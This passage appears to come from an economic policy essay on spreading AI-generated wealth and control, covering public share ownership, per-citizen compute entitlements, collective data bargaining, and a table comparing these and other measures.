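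Suppose an economy has two people, Rosa and Tom, and Rosa owns the robots that do all the work and bring in $1 million a year. A 50% tax shared equally leaves her with $750,000 and gives Tom $250,000. If Tom receives a quarter of the robots instead, each of them has the same income as under the tax. But a single change in the law could end Tom's income from the tax. As an owner, he has property that is harder to take away and a vote on what the robots do, although Rosa can still outvote him.

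Dynan and her co-authors give similar reasons why public ownership might last longer than a tax. They add that ownership is harder to avoid, because companies cut their tax bills to leave more for shareholders, who would include the public. This argument is persuasive for a company that pays dividends, but less so for one that reinvests everything.

Whether public share ownership transfers wealth depends on how the government gets the shares. If it borrows money to buy them at the market price, it pays up front for the profits that investors already expect, and gains only if profits from AI exceed those expectations. To transfer wealth, it has to take shares as a tax or receive them below their market value. A rule that covers only AI companies would also have to define an AI company, which will be difficult once most companies use AI.

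The public also has to decide who votes the shares. A national fund that never votes spreads income but leaves managers in charge, while one that votes gives the government more control over companies it also regulates. Individual accounts avoid that problem, but people who need cash may sell their shares. Growiec and his co-authors' proposal, which they call universal basic capital, would therefore ban people from selling or accumulating shares. The ban protects people's incomes but makes the shares feel less like property.

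### Computing power for every citizen

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that governments that distribute wealth could later withhold it. They suggest giving each person a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could use or lease to others. People could then withhold their computing power, as workers can now withhold their labour.

At present the entitlement would be worth little. If the United States has 72% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, there is about one for every 24 Americans. If half of this computing power went to citizens and each H100-equivalent rented for $2.50 an hour around the clock, each person would get roughly $460 a year. The value would rise if computing power became the main source of income, the situation the proposal is meant for.

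The leverage could matter sooner. If half the country's computing power needed citizens' keys and a fifth of citizens refused to lease theirs, 10% of the country's computing power would stop. In the strike example, workers could stop only 5% of output once AI had taken over most of their jobs. But people would have to act together, and anyone who had signed a ten-year lease could not withhold their key until it ended.

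A deeper weakness is that a key works only if the hardware enforces it. A worker can withhold her labour, but whoever designs the chips or runs the data centre might be able to bypass her key, and the government that issued it could cancel it. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the idea only a few sentences and doesn't explain how to prevent this. Until somebody does, the entitlement would protect people less from their own government, which was the original worry, than from companies.

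### Collective bargaining over data

AI developers also need information that people produce. Vincent and his co-authors want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool this information and have trusted organisations negotiate for them. The organisations would negotiate payment and how developers may use the information, so this measure could spread control as well as income. A nurses' association, for instance, might license its members' notes on condition that nurses can overrule any system trained on the notes.

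Suppose ten local newspapers cover much the same stories. A developer would pay up to $10 million for access to all of them, but losing any one would cost it only $200,000. Each newspaper can therefore expect at most $200,000 if they negotiate separately, or $2 million in total, while they can ask for up to $10 million if they negotiate together.

This leverage can disappear in several ways:

- Copying is almost free. If the developer can collect the articles from the open web, or train on the output of a model that has already read them, it has no reason to negotiate.
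- Some producers may stay outside. If three of the newspapers let the developer use their articles for free, and those are worth $8 million to it, the other seven can ask for at most $2 million.
- Competitors who set a price together look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state clearly that such groups are legal.
- Nobody can yet measure reliably how much a given set of data improves a model, so neither side knows what a fair price is.

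As developers train more on problems with checkable answers, they may also need less of some kinds of human writing. And a licence fee that OpenAI would hardly notice could keep a start-up out of the market and increase concentration. Vincent and his co-authors suggest licences that charge only the market leaders. That would avoid shutting out start-ups, provided the leaders couldn't get the same data through a smaller company.

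### The measures compared

| Measure | Target | Cost | Best evidence | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Number of suppliers | Legal work, and some useful mergers lost | The effect of large mergers on the concentration index | Companies grow without merging |
| Interoperability and portability | Power to leave | Compliance for suppliers, testing for users | UPI customers can change apps and still pay the same people | Users never rehearse a switch |
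| Open-weight models | Number of suppliers and power to leave | Misuse that nobody can reverse | Open models trail closed ones by months, not years | Developers stop publishing, or governments ban the best models |
| Public rails | Public ownership and competition | Building and running the network | UPI carries 86.7% of India's payment transactions | The operator abuses its position, or a few apps dominate |
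| National self-sufficiency | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Very high, especially for small countries | The security case for making chips in more places | The country still needs foreign chips and software |
| Wage insurance | Income of displaced workers | Half of lost pay for up to two years, within a fixed limit | Better short-run employment and earnings in the US programme | No new jobs to take |
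| Token tax | Income | Higher prices for consumers | A proposal and a theoretical model | Users run their own models, and software's share of income shrinks |
| Capital tax with a universal payment | Income | Over $5 trillion a year for $15,000 per American | Trials of smaller payments, which reduced work modestly to moderately | Capital moves abroad, or a later government cuts the payment |
| Public ownership stakes | Income and some control | The price of the shares, or a loss to present owners | Theory, and Norway's experience with an oil fund | The state misuses its votes, or citizens sell |
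| Compute entitlements | Bargaining power | A large part of the country's computing power | None beyond a brief proposal | Companies or the state bypass the keys |
| Data bargaining | Bargaining power and income | Dearer data, and the cost of organising | Small pilots in India and Kenya | Developers get the data elsewhere |
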